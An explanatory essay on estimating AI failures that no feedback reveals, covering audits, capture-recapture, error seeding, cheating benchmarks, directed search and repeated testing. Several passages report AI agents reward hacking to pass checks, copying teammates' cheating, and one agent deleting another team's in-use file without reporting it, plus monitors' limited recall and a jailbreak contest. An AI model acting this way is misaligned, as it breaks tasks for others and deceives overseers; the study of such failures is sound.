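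A perfect score can also come from a reward function that is far from the true one. Baur and colleagues measured this with EPIC distance, which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. In the cliff world, the full mixture scored 100, but its reward function was still 0.48 away from the true one. The policy did well because the reward function was accurate enough along its route, but the score doesn't show how the policy would do elsewhere. Metz and colleagues similarly found that agents trained on reward functions only weakly correlated with the true one learned to walk almost as well as the expert.

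Average reward also doesn't show whether two kinds of feedback reveal the same failures. Suppose there are ten failure regions and two kinds of feedback each reveal six of them. Combining the two leaves four regions unknown if they reveal the same six, but none if they share only two. The average reward could rise by the same amount in both cases, because more feedback about known failures also improves training.

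## Estimating the failures that no feedback has shown

Someone with a list of all ten failures can easily count the ones that two kinds of feedback both miss. Developers of a real model don't have a complete list, so they have to estimate how many failures theirs is missing.

### Random audits

The most direct method is to draw cases at random and check each one carefully, whether or not anyone complained about it. Suppose an auditor checks 300 independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that is

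(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

which drops below 5% once *p* is above 0.994%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

The limit applies only to the population she sampled. Three hundred summer trips in one city are a poor guide to winter trips in another city, and a retrained model needs a new audit. In the Catcher experiments, random states gave by far the best maps of blind spots, but only because the test version of the game already contained bad fruit.

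It also applies only to failures the auditor can recognise. The readers in Park and colleagues' study flagged 39.4% of the explanations that had a missing step. If auditors with the same success rate found nothing in 300 explanations, up to 2.5% of explanations could still have a missing step.

The cases must be independent too, which is doubtful when AI agents work in teams and can copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a cheat tends to spread through a whole team, 300 agents from ten teams are closer to ten cases than to 300, and ten cases without a failure only put the rate below 26%.

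Audits take a lot of work when failures are rare. To show that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 100,000 answers, auditors would have to check about 300,000 and find none that are dangerous. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours.

A low average failure rate can also hide many failure regions. When the car with fifty blind spots had forty-five left, it failed on 0.45% of trips, so an audit of 300 trips would have a 26% chance of finding no failures.

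The Good-Turing estimate uses the failures that a test found to predict how often unseen ones will happen. It divides the number of failure regions that came up exactly once by the number of cases tested. The car's original test of 1,000 trips found five blind spots, once each, so the estimate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. That is close to the 0.45% of trips on which the car later failed. The estimate doesn't measure how many blind spots remain unseen, because one that comes up on 0.5% of trips would give the same figure as fifty that each come up on 0.01%.

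### Overlap between two kinds of feedback

Capture-recapture estimates the number of failures that no feedback has shown. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If half of the next catch has marks, they have probably marked about half the fish.

Suppose a team finds 40 failures through users' edits and 30 through written critiques, with 20 on both lists. The edits revealed 20 of the 30 failures in the critiques, or two-thirds. If they also revealed two-thirds of all failures, the total is

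40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The team has seen 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different failures, so about 10 remain unseen. With numbers this small, the estimated total has a standard error of about 5 from chance alone.

This takes little extra work because the team already has both lists, but someone has to decide which entries describe the same failure. If the team overlooks 5 of the 20 matches, the estimated total rises from 60 to 80.

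The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the two kinds of feedback find failures independently. Suppose again that there are ten failure regions and each kind of feedback reveals six. If both reveal the same six, the estimate is 6 × 6 / 6 = 6, and the team concludes that it has found everything while four regions remain. If they share only two, the estimate is 6 × 6 / 2 = 18, and the team, which has already found all ten, searches for eight more that don't exist.

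Estimates that are too low are probably more common, because some failures are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose a model has 50 obvious failures and 50 subtle ones, and two kinds of feedback each reveal 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, each kind reveals 45 failures, 32.5 of which the other also reveals, so the estimated total is about 62. The team has seen about 57 and expects to find about five more, but more than 40 remain, nearly all of them subtle.

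Software engineers have tried the method on code reviews and other inspections, where several people look for defects in the same document. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared estimates with the actual number of defects. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The paper recommends the jackknife version, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with *k* inspectors, it takes the number of defects found and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one inspector found. If four inspectors find 50 defects, and 16 of those were each found by only one inspector, the estimate is 50 + (3/4) × 16 = 62.

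No formula can account for failures that nobody could have found. If another 40 failures look like successes to both users and critics, the lists of 40 and 30 stay the same, and so does the estimate of 60. It therefore makes more sense to compare kinds of feedback that miss failures for different reasons. Two AI reviewers are a poor choice because their criticisms overlap far more than those of two people.

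### Planting failures

A team can also measure the recall of a kind of feedback by planting failures and counting how many the feedback reveals, a method software engineers call error seeding. Suppose the team plants 50 faults in a model's answers and reviewers report 30 of them, a recall of 60%. If the reviewers also report 24 genuine faults, these are probably about 60% of the genuine faults, which suggests a total of about 40, with 16 unreported. But finding 30 out of 50 is compatible with a true recall of 46% to 72%, so the number unreported could be from about 9 to 28.

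Each kind of feedback needs its own test. For interventions, engineers could make a robot pick up a tray off centre at random times and count how often the supervisor takes over. For rankings, they could remove the bleeding warning from one answer in some pairs and count how often raters prefer the other. Anthropic tested approval requests this way with dangerous commands and measured a recall of 13.6%.

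These figures apply to real failures only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot, which is difficult to arrange. Litvak, for example, had to make his 100 planted errors harder to spot after a first set proved too easy. The team can also plant only the kinds of failure it thinks of.

Researchers can test a monitor on failures that a model has already produced instead of inventing them. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, built an AI monitor that reads the full record of a model's reasoning and actions and labels any cheating. To estimate how much the monitor misses, AISI ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the cheating rates it measures with the monitor as lower bounds. The estimated miss rate may also be too low, because the examples that people found were probably the easier ones to find.

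Checking only what a monitor flags takes less work, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of failures the monitor catches. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old test records for cheating. People confirmed every successful case it reported, but NIST warns that its tool may have missed others.

Comparing several detectors helps if they work differently. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edited test files to detect cheating on programming problems. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. That could mean little cheating was left to find, or that both methods missed the same cases. The paper also compared the detectors with human review, which helps to separate these explanations, but only as far as the reviewers could recognise the cheating.

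### Opportunities to cheat

A more reliable approach is to plant both an opportunity to fail and a way to detect the failure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer. Each task contains a loophole that leaves a detectable trace if the agent uses it, so a program can count the cheating without relying on a person or an AI judge to notice it. The agent is free to ignore the loophole, so the test measures how often it cheats as well as whether it can. However, the count is reliable only for cheating that uses the loopholes the designers built in.

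Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures cheating with 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Averaged over the scenarios, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

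Even an average cheating rate of 0.8% could hide a serious weakness. An agent would have that average if it cheated in 20% of runs in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others. The developers would need the results for each scenario to distinguish this from occasional cheating in all of them.

A set of scenarios also covers only the conditions that somebody staged. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheating accepted went on to cheat. A test of single agents would have missed nearly all of this. Such tests also need continuing work to stay useful, because a model trained on a scenario may behave well only in that scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason.

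### Searching where the model is confident

Directed search is meant to find as many failures as possible and does not measure a failure rate. It is most useful for confident errors, since a model's uncertainty about an answer can at least trigger a request for help.

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) set up a game that paid online workers to find web pages an automatic classifier would get wrong, such as a page of hate speech it would pass as harmless. Workers earned more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. They found confident errors that random checks rarely turned up. They could search anywhere on the web, not just among pages the developers had already collected.

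Developers now run such contests for language models. When Google DeepMind launched a test of simple questions in November 2026, it also offered $50,000 in prizes over three weeks for tasks that the best models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes for attacks that get past models' safeguards. In one tally on its site, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Of those attempts, 2.8% succeeded, and only 1,179 people succeeded at least once. Finding failures takes skill, so a contest may find few because its entrants lacked that skill.

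Prizes also encourage people to submit many examples of one type of error, because once they have found a type that pays, repeating it is easier than looking for a new one. Organisers who want to find a wide range of errors should therefore pay mainly for new types.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) developed a more systematic search in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats confidently labels a white dog as a cat. The method sorts the cases that the model is confident about into groups with similar features. A bandit algorithm then chooses which group to check next, favoring groups where people have found many errors and groups that they have hardly examined.

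Suppose a model has given 10,000 confident answers and 100 are wrong, all of them in one group of 500. Checking 200 answers at random would find two errors on average. If the method instead divides the answers into 20 groups of 500 and checks five in each, it uses 100 checks and has a 67% chance of finding at least one error in the bad group. If it finds one, it can use the other 100 checks in that group and find about 20 more. If the first five checks there find no errors, the bonus for groups with few checks should lead the method to check that group again later.

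The method does better than random checking only if the 100 errors are concentrated in some of the groups. Someone must also supply the correct answer for each case checked, and the quality of the groups depends on the features used to form them.

Neither contests nor bandits can replace a random audit, because they concentrate checks where failures are likely. Finding 20 errors in 100 such checks doesn't mean that 20% of the model's answers are wrong. When a search stops finding errors, there may still be others that its methods miss.

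### Repeating and varying the test

A single test can also miss a failure that happens only some of the time. If a model gets a question wrong on one try in six, asking the question once will miss the failure 83% of the time.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated and varied each question. Their test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three versions that have different names, wording or layout. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

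If a model is right on *c* of the six tries, the chance that four tries picked from the six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *c*. Six right answers give 1, and five give 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's consistency score. A model with 23 right answers out of 24 therefore scores 96% on single tries but only 33% for consistency.

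The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% for consistency, which requires getting all 16 tries right. Some of this drop is expected because a model has 16 chances to fail. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right on 97.8% of single tries, would get all 16 right only 70% of the time if its errors were independent. Its actual consistency score was 92.4% because most of its errors were on the same few questions. Developers learn little about a model like this by repeating a question, so testing new versions of the question is a better use of their effort. Across all the models, questions a model always got wrong and those it sometimes got wrong each caused roughly half of the shortfall.

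Testing a model on one version of a question was a poor substitute for testing it on the others. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A developer who tested one of the four at random would miss such a failure at least three times out of four. Failure regions can evidently be small, so a model that handles one ambulance correctly may mishandle another.

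Different models often failed on the same version of a question. In one family of four versions, about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11. Comparing the answers of two such models would often mean comparing two wrong answers.

These scores overstate how often models fail on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong. Writing good questions also took a lot of work. Of the 251 families whose original question people could solve, the researchers discarded 115 because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or versions that changed the task.

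An AI model graded the answers, and another model reviewed those marked wrong. The reviewer judged only 3% of them possibly correct, so the grader rarely marked an answer wrong by mistake. That review can't show how many wrong answers the grader accepted, but a random audit of the answers marked right would give an estimate.

### When people have blind spots too

All of these methods need someone to recognise a failure, and people have blind spots too. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the types of question that people found hard tended to be easy for the models, and vice versa. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. People and models answered slightly different sets of questions, but the results suggest that each could catch many of the other's mistakes.

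Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, designed a system in which a person and an agent share a task and hand control to whichever is less likely to be in a blind spot. The agent trained in a simulator that leaves out some features of the real world, and the person gave a limited number of demonstrations. The system first uses imitation learning on the demonstrations to identify features that the person relies on and the agent ignores, such as flashing lights that a driver might respond to. It then compares what the person and the agent would do, both in the simulator and in the demonstrations, and uses the mismatches to train models that predict each one's blind spots.

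In experiments on two tasks, the system identified the blind spots accurately and avoided dangerous errors by transferring control. Unlike the earlier studies' maps of blind spots, it doesn't treat the person as always right. If a tired driver drifted out of her lane on a motorway, for example, the car would have reason to take over instead of learning from what she did.

Suppose the car and the driver each have blind spots in 10% of situations. If these are independent, both are blind in only 1% of situations, and perfect hand-overs would prevent all the other failures. If the blind spots are the same, hand-overs prevent no failures. Hand-overs also depend on the system predicting the blind spots correctly, and a real driver needs a few seconds to take control.

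Mismatches can't reveal a blind spot that the person and the agent share, because both then do the same thing. In Britain, a doctor driving to an emergency may use a flashing green light. If neither a self-driving car nor the human driver it is compared with knows what the light means, both will carry on driving, and the data will show no mismatch.
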